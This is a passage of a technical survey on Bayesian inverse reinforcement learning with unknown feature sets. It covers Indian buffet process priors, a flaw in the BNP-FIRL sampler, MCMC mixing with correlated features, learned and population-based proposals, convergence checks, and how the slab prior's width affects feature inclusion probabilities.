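The learner also needs a prior on Z that leaves the number of columns open. Choi and Kim use the Indian buffet process. *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* (Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich, 2006) explains this process using a restaurant analogy. Customers enter one at a time and walk past a buffet with infinitely many dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. Customer i takes each previously tried dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who tried it, and then tries Poisson(α/i)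 new dishes.

In BNP-FIRL the customers are atomic features and the dishes are composite features. One possible draw with four atomic features is:

| Atomic feature | Composite 1 | Composite 2 | Composite 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soil is wet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone watching | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In the sun | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"On the bed" started two formulas. "Soil is wet" was then added to the first, which had probability 1/2, and "someone watching" was added to the same formula with probability 2/3. "In the sun" had a 3/4 probability of being added to the first formula, but it started a new one instead. A separate fair coin flip then determines whether each entry is negated.

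Ghahramani and colleagues derive the process from a model with a fixed number of columns, K. Each column has its own probability that an entry is 1, which averages just under α/K. As K grows, each column becomes emptier on average, so the expected number of 1s in the table never exceeds M × α. In the limit there are infinitely many columns, but only finitely many contain a 1.

The expected number of non-empty columns is α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M), where M is the number of atomic features. With α = 1, that is about 4 for 31 atomic features and 5.4 for 128, so a much longer list of atomic features adds few composite ones.

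The order in which customers arrive does not affect the probability of the finished table, so the sampler can treat whichever atomic feature it is updating as the last to arrive.

Popular dishes also attract more customers, which tends to make formulas long here. With 31 atomic features and α = 1, the prior gives an average of 31 entries in about four columns, or nearly eight conditions per formula. A formula with eight conditions is rarely true anywhere. The switches in x counteract this. They come from *The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model* (Rai and Daumé, 2009), which uses the buffet to group genes into pathways. Most genes in such data belong to no pathway, but under the plain buffet an irrelevant gene is still likely to join popular pathways. Rai and Daumé therefore gave each gene a switch for whether it takes part at all. In BNP-FIRL, the prior on these switches controls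 how many atomic features the formulas use, while α controls how many formulas there are.

### One sweep of the sampler

The likelihood is the Boltzmann model applied to long-run reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method. Each sweep of the sampler has four stages:

1. For each atomic feature, it computes the likelihood with the x switch on and with it off, multiplies each by the prior probability, and draws the new setting in proportion.
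2. It redraws each negation switch in U in the same way. The prior is even, so only the likelihood counts.
3. It takes each atomic feature in turn and redraws its membership of every formula that has at least one other member. If s of the other atomic features belong to the formula, the prior odds of joining are s to M − s. It then proposes a Poisson(α/M) number of new formulas that contain only this atomic feature, with negations and weights from their priors.
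4. It nudges each weight by a random amount and accepts or rejects the change.

With 31 atomic and 4 composite features, one sweep can mean solving the planning problem again about 300 times.

The proposal of new formulas in the third stage changes the number of features. Choi and Kim accept it with probability min(1, ρ), where

ρ = P(D | old and new formulas) / P(D | old formulas)

The acceptance ratio has no explicit penalty for adding features, for the same reason as in the flower bed example. The prior ratio contains the Poisson probability of the number of new formulas, the probabilities of their negations and the densities of their weights. The proposal draws all of these from the same distributions, so the same quantities appear in the denominator and cancel. The weights come directly from their prior, so the Jacobian is 1. The penalty comes from how rarely the sampler proposes new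 features. With α = 1 and 31 atomic features, it proposes no new formula 97% of the time.

### The missing deletion

This cancellation depends on a reverse move. *Modeling Dyadic Data with Binary Latent Factors*, by Meeds, Ghahramani and colleagues, explains it for an earlier buffet model. The sampler replaces all the columns that belong to one row alone with a new set, which is often empty. The reverse move draws the old set from the same Poisson distribution as the new set, so the prior probability of the old set cancels as well, and the likelihood ratio is the correct acceptance ratio.

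Under the algorithm printed for BNP-FIRL, however, the number of composite features can rise or stay the same but never fall. The pseudocode and the equation for ρ put the new columns beside all the existing ones, including those that belong only to the current atomic feature. The membership updates skip any formula that has no other member, so its last member can never leave, and no step removes a column. Turning off an x switch can empty a formula of conditions, but the column stays, and an "and" with no conditions is true everywhere.

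A sampler that follows these rules exactly does not converge to the posterior. In the flower bed example, a chain with births and no deaths would accept the flower bed as a feature within a few attempts and keep it forever, so its estimate of the inclusion probability would approach 1 instead of 0.79. In BNP-FIRL with α = 1, the sampler proposes about one new composite feature per sweep, so a long run would accumulate many features.

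Choi and Kim may well have run a better algorithm than the one they printed. They take their updates from Rai and Daumé, who follow Meeds and colleagues for this step, and they report short feature lists. But each list comes from the single most probable sample, which could be an early one, so its length doesn't settle which algorithm they ran. Their tests of prediction and lost value still show how good the learned rewards were, because those tests don't depend on whether the sampler was correct. But the printed algorithm doesn't give a trustworthy probability that there are four features rather than five.

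The replacement move would fix this, and so would explicit births and deaths. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Modeling of Multiple Related Time Series via the Beta Process*, use the second approach to find shared behaviours, such as jumping jacks and twists, in recordings of people exercising. Half the time their sampler proposes one new feature, and otherwise it picks one of the existing private features to delete. Proposals no longer come from the Poisson prior, so the prior no longer cancels. In BNP-FIRL's terms, a first private formula for an atomic feature would have

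A = likelihood ratio × α/M

With α = 1 and 31 atomic features, the sampler would be certain to accept a new formula only if it made the behaviour at least 31 times as probable. The sampler would attempt many more births than before and accept a smaller share of them. Fox and colleagues chose this method because replacing whole sets had extremely low acceptance rates in large models like theirs.

### Four features against twenty-one

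The main comparisons are with two methods that also build rewards from simpler measurements. FIRL, from *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), also makes conjunctions of atomic features, but only one composite feature can apply in each state. GPIRL, which Levine, Koltun and Popović introduced in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), uses a smooth function instead of formulas, so states with similar features get similar rewards. Each feature has a scale that determines how much a difference in that feature counts when comparing states, and a scale of zero removes the feature. GPIRL learns only one set of scales, so it doesn't estimate the probability that a feature matters.

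Choi and Kim ran the first comparison on a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. A simulated agent could move in four directions or stay put, but 30% of its actions sent it in a random direction instead. Each atomic feature had the form "closer than j squares to the nearest object of colour i", and four colours gave 128 features. Among squares closer than 3 to colour 1, the true reward was 1 for those also closer than 2 to colour 2 and −2 for the rest. The reward was 0 on all other squares, and the other colours did not affect it.

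Choi and Kim scored each method by the value an agent loses when it follows the learned reward instead of the true one, both on the training grids and on new grids with different objects. With optimal demonstrations, BNP-FIRL beat FIRL and performed about as well as GPIRL. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, BNP-FIRL beat both. They suspect this is because its likelihood is more robust to noise.

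BNP-FIRL used 4 features, compared with 21 for FIRL:

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Closer than 3 to colour 1 and closer than 2 to colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Closer than 3 to colour 1 and not closer than 2 to colour 2 |
| −7.29 | As above, and closer than 9 to colour 3 |
| 0.51 | Not closer than 9 to colour 3 |

The first two rows are the correct features, and they would have been enough. The other two involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. The true penalty is twice the size of the bonus, but the learned penalty, measured relative to neutral squares, is 2.2 times the bonus near colour 3 and only 1.3 times the bonus far from it.

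These four features are the most probable sample, and the paper gives no distribution over the number of features and no inclusion probabilities. A reader therefore can't tell whether the learner gave colour 3 a high probability of mattering or only, say, 55%. If the sampler worked correctly, counting the samples that contain each atomic feature would have given the inclusion probabilities without extra sampling.

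The second task was a simulated three-lane highway with 31 atomic features for speed, lane and distance to other vehicles. The demonstrator liked to drive fast but avoided the two highest speeds near police. BNP-FIRL again beat FIRL and did slightly worse than GPIRL, although the rewards learned by BNP-FIRL and GPIRL both looked very similar to the true one. Levine and colleagues had already tested GPIRL on grids with increasing numbers of irrelevant colours, which reduced its performance less than FIRL's. GPIRL therefore shares BNP-FIRL's main advantages over FIRL, except for the readable formulas.

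### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

Programs generated the demonstrations for both of those tasks. For the third, Choi and Kim used GPS records of 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, on a map with 20,531 road segments. The atomic features described the type of road, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the road was one-way, and the angle of each turn. Each method predicted the routes of trips held out from training, given their start and end points. The table shows the percentage of turns each method got right and the percentage of the distance on the correct roads.

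| Method | Turns | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 | 32.91 |
| Weights from how often drivers used each feature | 83.79 | 43.42 |
| Maximum-entropy method | 80.27 | 42.80 |
| MAP-BIRL | 84.97 | 46.87 |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22 | 48.42 |
| BNP-FIRL, average of samples | 86.28 | 48.70 |

MAP-BIRL finds the single most probable set of weights for all the atomic features and builds no new features. BNP-FIRL with averaging improved on its predictions by 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for routes. The most probable sample alone gave most of that gain. Averaging over structures added 0.06 points for turns and 0.28 for routes, less than BNP-FIRL's standard errors of about 0.2 and 0.6 points. On this evidence, building new features improved the predictions a little, and keeping the uncertainty about them hardly helped.

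That may be because the test suits a single best answer. The held-out trips came from the same taxis in the same city, where structures that fit the training trips equally well tend to predict the same turns. In the sun-and-flowers example, the structures disagreed only on a street that had one feature without the other, and the taxi data contain no such street by design.

The most probable sample had nine features. Six were atomic features, such as "hard left turn", which had the largest penalty. The most elaborate feature penalised turns on a highway, except for the soft right turn that leads to an exit ramp. One of its conditions, "not a secondary street", was redundant because a highway is never a secondary street. The sampler counts the formulas with and without that condition as different structures, although they apply to the same roads. So the number of conditions in a formula is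 a poor guide to how complicated the driver's preference is, and the posterior probability of a single preference may be split among many formulas.

The weights also have to be interpreted together, because several features can apply to the same road. Choi and Kim conclude that the drivers preferred primary streets, which had a penalty of 0.11, to highways, which had a penalty of 0.27. But another feature adds a penalty of 0.41 to every road that is neither a highway nor one-way. For a driver going straight on a two-lane road with a limit of 30 to 40 mph, the learned reward is −0.52 on a two-way primary street and −0.27 on a highway, which favors the highway. Most of the apparent dislike of highways comes from a separate penalty of 1.38 for speed limits above 40 mph. Choi and Kim attribute the dislike to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles.

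None of the three experiments tested whether the learner was cautious. They measured lost value and correct predictions, and the learner had to choose one policy or route each time. It could not ask the driver a question or avoid roads on which its samples disagreed. BNP-FIRL averages its samples into a single reward, which removes the disagreement before planning.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, the 2017 paper that classed BNP-FIRL as feature selection, uses the buffet process differently. It infers both the hidden features and their number from noisy observations of states, so nobody has to supply a list of conditions. Each feature favours particular actions, and the model adds up these influences to predict what the agent will do. Because the model doesn't learn a reward, it can imitate a driver but gives a planner no reward to optimise if the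 roads change.

### When the unknown number is the number of rewards

Some methods with similar names infer how many reward functions produced the data, rather than how many features there are. For example, the seven detours and one crossing might come from one person with a moderate dislike of walking on flowers, or from two people, one who always goes round and one who doesn't care.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim) presents a method that groups trajectories and learns one reward per group, using a Dirichlet process as the prior on the groups. Under this prior, a trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. An earlier method by other researchers required someone to specify the maximum number of groups.

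If each walk is treated as a separate trajectory, α = 1, and the seven detours already share a reward with a weight of −2 on the bed, the prior gives the eighth walk a 7/8 chance of sharing that reward and a 1/8 chance of having its own. Crossing the bed has probability 0.12 under the shared reward and 0.5 on average under a new one, because the slab is symmetric. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching crossing probability gives 0.104 and 0.063, so there is about a 37% chance that the crossing came from a different reward.

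This sampler handles deletion correctly. When it reassigns the only trajectory in a group, the group disappears, and the same step can create it again. Because deletion has a proper reverse move, the likelihood ratio the sampler uses is a valid acceptance ratio.

On a simulated highway with three kinds of driver, the method found 3.1 groups on average with a normal prior on the weights and 3.3 with a uniform prior. The average loss in value was 0.36 with the normal prior and 0.35 with the uniform prior, compared with 0.52 for learning a separate reward from each trajectory.

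The features stayed fixed throughout. In another experiment, on a grid of 16 regions, each region's weight in each true reward had a 0.8 probability of being exactly zero. The learner could infer how many rewards there were, but its uniform and normal priors gave no probability to a weight of exactly zero, so it could never conclude that a region didn't matter to any of them.

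## Why do samplers over feature sets get stuck?

Reversible-jump sampling gives the right probability for each reward structure if it runs for long enough. How long that takes depends on mixing, which is how quickly the chain moves through all the probable regions of the posterior. A chain that mixes badly can spend its whole run on one set of features and never reach another that is just as probable, so its output wrongly makes the first set look certain.

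### Births in the wrong place

The sampler has to draw a weight for the new feature in a birth move, and most weights drawn blindly make the fit worse. Suppose the robot has now watched 80 walks past the flower bed, with 70 detours and 10 crossings, the same ratio as before. The current reward gives the bed its best-fitting weight, −1.95. The sampler proposes to add sunshine, which coincided with the bed on every walk, and draws its weight from the same slab. The two weights add up on these walks, so any draw far from zero makes the fit worse. The average acceptance probability is about 17%, even with prior odds of 1:1 on the new feature. With 800 walks it is about 5%, because the extra data narrow the range of good weights while the slab stays just as wide.

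Van Assen and Hinne repeat an example from Hastie and Green that shows how much it matters where a sampler's proposals are centred. The sampler jumps between two models of goal counts from 1,040 English football matches, one with a single parameter and one with a second parameter for extra variability. It accepted essentially none of the proposals for the second parameter when they were centred on 1.0, and 58% when they were centred on 0.015. But choosing 0.015 required knowing roughly where the posterior was, and an engineer won't know that for a feature the sampler has just constructed.

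### Two features that always coincide

Correlated features can trap a chain even when it chooses weights perfectly. To see this, average over the weights exactly, so that the chain moves only among structures. Keep the 80 walks, and give each feature a prior inclusion probability of 0.001, which would suit a list of 1,000 features. Considering only bed and sun, the four structures are:

| Structure | Marginal likelihood (neither = 1) | Prior (neither = 1) | Posterior probability |
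|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.00000005 |
| Bed only | 10.2 billion | 1/999 | 0.4998 |
| Sun only | 10.2 billion | 1/999 | 0.4998 |
| Both | 9.2 billion | 1/998,001 | 0.0005 |

At each step, the chain picks one of the two switches at random and proposes to flip it. It accepts the flip with probability equal to the new structure's posterior probability divided by the old one's, capped at 1. From "bed only", it accepts removing the bed about once in 10 million attempts and adding the sun about once in 1,107. Once it reaches "both", its next step removes one of the two features, and half the time it removes the sun, which returns the chain to "bed only". So the chain crosses from "bed only" to "sun only" about once every 2 × 1,107 × 2, or 4,400, steps.

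With all 1,000 features on the list, the chain rarely even picks the right switch, and a crossing takes about 2.2 million steps. A run of 100,000 steps that starts at "bed only" has about a 96% chance of never crossing. If it never crosses, its estimated inclusion probability will be close to 1 for the bed and close to 0 for the sun, when both should be 0.50. The robot would be nearly certain that sunshine is irrelevant, although the walks provide no evidence for that.

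The barrier in this example comes from the prior. "Both" fits the walks as well as either feature alone, and its marginal likelihood is only 10% lower. With a prior inclusion probability of 1/2, "Both" would have a posterior probability of 0.31, and the chain would cross about once every six steps. A small inclusion probability limits the harm from irrelevant features on a long list, but it also makes the posterior harder to sample.

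A swap move removes one feature and adds another in the same step, so the chain never has to pass through "both" or "neither". "Bed only" and "sun only" are equally probable, so the sampler always accepts a swap between them. On the long list, a swap from "bed only" has a 1 in 999 chance of picking the sun. If half of all steps are swaps, a crossing takes about 2,000 steps instead of 2.2 million. If the chain also carries weights, the swap should transfer the bed's −1.95 to the sun, because drawing a new weight would bring back the problem of blind births.

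Statisticians have seen the same problem in practice. In *MCMC algorithms for Bayesian variable selection in the logistic regression model* (2014), a sampler that only added and deleted variables always performed worst in the simulations, and it got "seriously stuck" on real data. *Dimension-free Relaxation Times of Informed MCMC Samplers on Discrete Spaces* (2024) describes an earlier proof that adding swaps can be enough to solve this. With p candidate variables, n observations and a cap of s on the number of included variables, the required number of steps grows no faster than pns² log p under mild assumptions, which is far slower than the growth in the number of structures, 2ᵖ. The proof needs swaps because a chain that has reached the cap with a wrong variable included can't add the right one until it has deleted something useful. In one example, three variables have correlations of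 −0.8, −0.6 and 0.9, and a chain can get stuck in this way at the structure with only the second and third.

*Adaptive MCMC for Bayesian variable selection in generalised linear models* (2023) warns that swapping one pair at a time may still be slow for long lists. It mentions tempering as a remedy when correlated variables produce several peaks. Tempering raises the posterior to a power below 1, which makes the valleys between peaks shallower. At a power of 1/2, for example, the chain would accept adding the sun once in 33 attempts instead of once in 1,107. *Mode jumping MCMC for Bayesian variable selection in GLMM* (2016) deals with peaks that lie far apart, and some of its proposals change several switches at once.

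### The price of each step

In ordinary regression, a computer can make millions of attempts cheaply. A reward learner may have to solve a planning problem for each one. One sweep of BNP-FIRL, Choi and Kim's method, shows how this adds up. With 31 atomic and 4 composite features, the sweep needs at most this many new likelihoods:

| Update | Count | New likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Switch for each atomic feature | 31 | 31 |
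| Negation of each atomic feature in each formula | 31 × 4 | 124 |
| Membership of each atomic feature in each formula | 31 × 4 | 124 |
| Proposal of new formulas for each atomic feature | 31 | 31 |
| Weight of each formula | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 314 |

The two feature counts come from different experiments, so the total is only an illustration. A careful program would also skip some of the work. Negating a condition that isn't in a formula changes nothing, for example, and most proposals of new formulas are empty. At the full count, 10,000 sweeps would need 3.14 million planning solutions, which would take 52 minutes at a millisecond each or about six years at a minute each.

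Slow mixing multiplies this computing time. If each step took a minute, the 2.2 million steps between bed and sun would take more than four years, and the 2,000 steps with swaps would take 33 hours.

### Learning where to jump

Recent work tries to replace blind births with learned proposals. *A Novel Framework Using Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (Yin and Jiao, 2026) uses normalizing flows, which are chains of invertible functions that turn a simple distribution, such as a standard normal, into a complicated one. Each structure gets a flow that turns normal draws into plausible weights for that structure. To jump, the sampler runs the current structure's flow backwards to convert its weights into normal draws, adds or drops draws to match the new number of weights, and runs the new structure's flow forwards. If the flows were exact, the acceptance probability would depend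 only on the structures, not the weights.

An earlier version of flow-based proposals needed samples from each structure's posterior before training could start. Yin and Jiao instead train the flows with variational inference, which needs only draws from the simple distribution that the flows transform. They tested the method on three problems: an artificial one with two models, a choice between two and three hidden factors behind six exchange rates, and a regression with four candidate models. It did better than the earlier flow-based proposals on all three. Training also yields estimates of the marginal likelihoods, which could help choose which structures to propose.

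Four models is a small test, though, and the training takes a lot of computation for rewards. Each training step evaluates the likelihood at 256 draws, which could mean solving 256 planning problems. It also requires the gradient of the likelihood, so the program would have to differentiate through the planner.

Learned proposals don't help at every stage of a run. In *Learned proposals in trans-dimensional inference are optimal at equilibrium, not during assembly*, Sasli, Karnesis and colleagues (2026) studied a sampler that reconstructs a gravitational-wave signal from an unknown number of short waves. They compared two ways of proposing births, or new waves to add: a hand-designed proposal that looked for whatever the current fit was missing, and a learned one that drew from a flow trained on the waves the chain had already included. They ran each version ten times for up to 72,000 steps,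 with a stopping rule fixed in advance that required, among other things, that the distribution over the number of waves had settled.

| | Hand-designed births | Learned births |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the stopping rule | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Steps needed in those runs | 61,400 | 12,000 to 49,200 |
| Typical number of waves after 400 steps | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Accepted births and deaths | about 10% | about 10% |

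The learned births were slower at first because waves already in the fit are a poor guide to what is missing. Once the fit is good, the sampler mainly needs to exchange one plausible wave for another, so the waves it has already seen become useful. Sasli and colleagues predict that switching from hand-designed to learned births partway through would beat using either alone, but they haven't tested this. In a harder problem with 30 overlapping waves, the hand-designed births stayed ahead for as long as they could run the sampler.

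A reward learner could copy the hand-designed births by finding choices that the current reward predicts badly and proposing features that set those choices apart. Finding these choices requires a planning solution for the current reward, which the sampler already has. This makes the idea more attractive than another variant that Sasli and colleagues tried, which generated four candidates per birth and chose among them by likelihood. That variant doubled the acceptance rate but needed four likelihood evaluations per birth.

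### Covering many structures at once

Another approach replaces the single chain with a large population of samples. Van Assen and Hinne's method, anchored reversible-jump sequential Monte Carlo, starts with thousands of samples from the prior and brings in the data gradually by raising the likelihood to a power that increases from 0 to 1. Each sample stores a set of weights for every candidate structure, including those it isn't currently using. The algorithm smooths the stored weights for each structure into a distribution and draws proposals from it. A sample can jump directly between any two structures, so it could go from "bed only" to "sun only" without passing through "both".

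In a test on a regression with four candidate variables, and so 16 possible structures, this sampler accepted 47% of jumps, compared with 17% for a sampler that added or removed one variable at a time. It also produced 136 effective samples per second, compared with 49.6. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the sampler's correlated draws. Counting the time to compile the program reduces the advantage in effective samples per second from 2.7 times to about 2 times.

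In a factor-analysis test, the population method produced about 580 times as many effective samples per second as a flow-based sampler. Most of that difference probably comes from hardware, because the population method ran on a GPU and the flow-based sampler ran on a CPU. The two methods had similar acceptance rates, at 7% and 8%.

Storing weights for every structure works for 16 structures but not when there are many features. With 20 features, each sample would hold about 10 million weights. The method also evaluates the likelihood of every stored set of weights at each stage. In the regression test, 20,000 samples with 16 structures each required 320,000 evaluations per stage, and for a reward learner each evaluation could require solving a planning problem.

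Variational inference fits one distribution to all the structures and their weights instead of running a chain. In *Structured Dimension-Matched Joint Variational Transdimensional Inference* (Yin and Jiao, 2026), the structures form a tree. The method starts with no optional features and repeatedly either adds one or stops, and the probabilities of these decisions determine the probability of each structure. A normalizing flow shared by all the structures generates their weights. The main test compared the method with an earlier variational method on ten datasets, using seven optional variables, which give 128 possible structures.

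Error was measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and estimated probabilities for any group of structures. A long reversible-jump run stood in for the true probabilities. After 2,000 training updates, the average error was 0.205 for the tree method and 0.427 for the earlier method. After 30,000 updates, the errors were 0.252 and 0.260. The tree method therefore learned faster but ended up hardly better, and its error rose with more training. An error of 0.25 is large when the goal is to learn whether a feature matters, because a feature with a true inclusion probability of 0.50 could be given an estimate of 0.75.

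The error has a known cause. For a given quality of fit to the weights, the training objective is best satisfied by

estimated probability of a structure ∝ true probability × exp(−δ)

where δ measures how badly the flow approximates that structure's weights. If δ is 0.5 for one structure and 0 for another, the first loses about 40% of its probability relative to the second, for reasons unrelated to the data. Structures with coinciding features could suffer from this, because the weights trade off against each other and are harder to approximate.

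The test also used about 31 million likelihood evaluations per dataset. With only 128 structures, a reward learner could more easily estimate each structure's marginal likelihood separately. None of these methods was designed for reward learning, and their tests provide little evidence of how they would perform when every evaluation requires planning.

### Working backwards from action values

Two methods designed for reward learning avoid the repeated planning. They work with action values. The optimal action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. Finding Q from a reward requires planning, but finding the reward from Q takes one line:

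R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. If an action has a value of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best value in the next state is equally likely to be 8 or 6, the reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 7 = 3.7.

ValueWalk, the 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, samples Q directly. It computes the likelihood of the person's choices from Q and the prior from the implied reward, correcting for how the conversion from Q to reward changes volumes. The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so the sampler can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the posterior to propose long moves that it usually accepts. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample on square grids. PolicyWalk is Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler.

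| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original. Better moves account for a factor of about 13, and avoiding planning for the remaining factor of 24. But ValueWalk still needed 2 to 19 hours of computation on control tasks with continuous states.

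Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sampling with a neural network that outputs a normal distribution over action values. On 100 random grids, their method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for Chan and van der Schaar's faster variational method. It also learned two Atari games from screen images. Its average scores were 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong imitation method that gives no uncertainty about the reward.

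Neither method handles a changing feature set, and adding support for one would be difficult. ValueWalk needs as many unknown values as unknown rewards, so a grid with 144 states and a reward for each state requires 144 values. A reward built from three features has only three weights, so the values it can produce form a three-dimensional surface inside a 144-dimensional space. A sampler that moves freely through that space will essentially never land on the surface. Sampling the three weights directly would solve this, but it would bring back the planning that ValueWalk avoids.

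The normal distribution causes a further problem for the variational method. In the bed-and-sun example, the penalty for crossing a bed in the shade is either zero or about 1.9, with equal probability. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread is centred on a penalty of about 1, which has almost no probability under the true posterior.

### How to tell that a chain is stuck

The usual checks can miss this problem. Many track a continuous quantity, such as the likelihood, but "bed only" and "sun only" give every walk the same probability, so the likelihood looks equally steady whether or not the chain ever crosses between them. Acceptance rates are no more helpful, since they were the same for both kinds of birth in Sasli and colleagues' comparison. *Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo and multi-model samplers* (2010) recommends checking convergence across structures as well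 as within each one, for example with a statistical test on the sequence of structures visited. *Convergence diagnostics for MCMC draws of a categorical variable* (2017) also argues for testing the discrete variable directly.

Counting how often the chain changes structure helps in estimating the error in the structure probabilities. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Transdimensional Markov Chain Monte Carlo Using Discrete Markov Models* (Heck, Overstall and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this. It counts the moves from each structure to each other structure, generates many sets of transition probabilities consistent with those counts, and calculates the long-run share of time the chain would spend in each structure under each set. The spread of these shares shows how precise the structure probabilities are. In the paper's illustration, two sequences of 100 steps had effective sample sizes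 of 96 and 8.

After a million steps, the chain that considers only bed and sun and crosses every 4,400 steps has an effective sample size of only about 226. Its standard error for the probability of "bed only" is therefore about 0.033, while a formula that treats the steps as independent gives 0.0005.

Counting transitions can't reveal a structure that the chain never reached. Heck and colleagues' default gives no weight to unvisited structures, so a chain that stays at "bed only" would appear very precise. Sasli and colleagues' stopping rule, which compares the two halves of a run, fails in the same way, because the two halves of a stuck chain agree. Their rule can also reject a run that isn't stuck. At 24,000 steps, random variation alone typically produced a difference of 0.06 between the halves, so no sampler could be expected to meet the threshold of 0.02. There is still no standard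 test. In *A story about a tipsy kangaroo* (2026), which applies reversible-jump sampling to gravitational waves, the software runs for a fixed number of steps by default, and users can check whether the share of time in each model has stabilised.

Green's original suggestion was to run several independent chains and compare their answers. If each chain falls at random into "bed only" or "sun only" and stays there, four chains will all agree by chance one time in eight, and eight chains one time in 128. Choosing the starting points deliberately is more efficient. Before sampling, an engineer can compute, without any planning, how closely each pair of features varies together across the options the person chose between. For each pair that nearly coincides, the engineer can start one chain with the first feature and another with the second. If the two chains still disagree at the end, neither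 chain's inclusion probabilities can be trusted.

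## How much does the prior decide which features count?

Even when a sampler mixes perfectly, its answer depends on the prior. The flower bed's inclusion probability of 0.79 was computed with a normal slab with a standard deviation of 2, even prior odds and a rationality parameter of 1, and none of these settings can be learned from the eight walks. The slab's standard deviation, or width, has the least intuitive effect. Widening the slab to express ignorance about a weight can make the learner more confident that the weight is zero.

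### Why a vague slab favours zero

A wide prior is usually harmless when the only question is how large a quantity is. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, work through the standard case of n measurements with variance 1 and average ȳ, and a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The posterior mean is

(μ/τ² + nȳ) / (1/τ² + n)

As τ grows, the terms that contain it vanish and the estimate approaches ȳ, so widening the prior beyond a certain point barely changes the estimate.

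Whether the quantity is exactly zero is a different matter. Villa and Walker (2017), in *On the mathematics of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, give a short derivation. Take one measurement x of a weight, with a standard error of 1, and compare a weight of zero with a normal slab of width σ. The Bayes factor in favour of including the feature is

exp(x²σ² / (2(1 + σ²))) / √(1 + σ²)

As σ grows, the top of this fraction levels off at exp(x²/2), but the bottom keeps growing. A measurement three standard errors from zero gives a Bayes factor of 8.6 at width 10, 0.90 at width 100 and 0.09 at width 1,000. A wide enough slab therefore favours leaving the feature out, whatever the measurement. This is the Lindley–Bartlett effect, which Dennis Lindley and M. S. Bartlett both discussed in 1957.

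Lindley's version kept the slab fixed and increased the number of observations. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives an example in which the estimate is 1.96 standard errors from zero after 16,818 observations. A conventional test rejects zero at the 5% level, while a Bayesian who started from even odds gives zero a probability of 95%. The mathematics is the same as for a widening slab, because more observations shrink the standard error relative to the slab's width.

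Robert sees no paradox in this. A slab that spreads its probability over an enormous range puts almost none of it near the values that the data support, so a learner with no idea what the weight would be has no good reason to prefer the slab to a weight of exactly zero. Bayes factors therefore need a realistic slab.

The effect also appears at ordinary slab widths. *Bayesian variable selection in multiple regression* (2014), a post on the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, predicts average SAT scores in US states from spending per pupil and the percentage of students who take the exam. The model that leaves out spending has a posterior probability of 64% with a slab of width 10 and 17% with a slab of width 1, though the estimated coefficients hardly change.

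### The flower bed at seven widths

The next table repeats the flower-bed calculation, with seven detours and one crossing, for different slabs. The last column is the bed's weight in the averaged reward.

| Slab width | Bayes factor | Inclusion probability | Mean weight if included | Averaged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.64 | −0.51 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.75 | −1.12 | −0.83 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.79 | −1.75 | −1.38 |
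| 5 | 2.5 | 0.72 | −2.26 | −1.62 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.58 | −2.40 | −1.40 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −2.45 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.01 | −2.45 | −0.04 |

The slab width of 2 is almost exactly the one that most favours including the bed, so no normal slab centred on zero gives an inclusion probability above 0.79. As the width increases from 10 to 100, the estimated size of the weight barely changes, but the inclusion probability falls from 0.58 to 0.13.

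For a wide slab, the Bayes factor is roughly 14.6/σ, so doubling the width roughly halves it. The area under P(D | w) over all weights is exactly 1/7, and a wide slab is nearly flat where P(D | w) is high, with a height of about 0.4/σ. The marginal likelihood is therefore about 0.4/(7σ), and dividing it by 1/256 gives the Bayes factor.

A wide slab is also a much stronger assumption than it seems. At width 100, about 96% of its probability is on weights that would make the person choose the same route more than 99% of the time, compared with about 2% at width 2. One crossing in eight walks is strong evidence against nearly all of those weights.

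The width matters less with more data. After 80 walks in the same proportion, the Bayes factor is about 10 billion at width 2 and still about 330 million at width 100. Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras (2012), in *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions*, found the same with 25 measurements of a wind-driven generator, whose output had a correlation of 0.978 with the logarithm of wind speed. The model that included wind speed kept a posterior probability close to 1 even when they multiplied the slab's variance by 10²⁸. The prior matters most for features with modest evidence, and many features will have only modest evidence after a few demonstrations.

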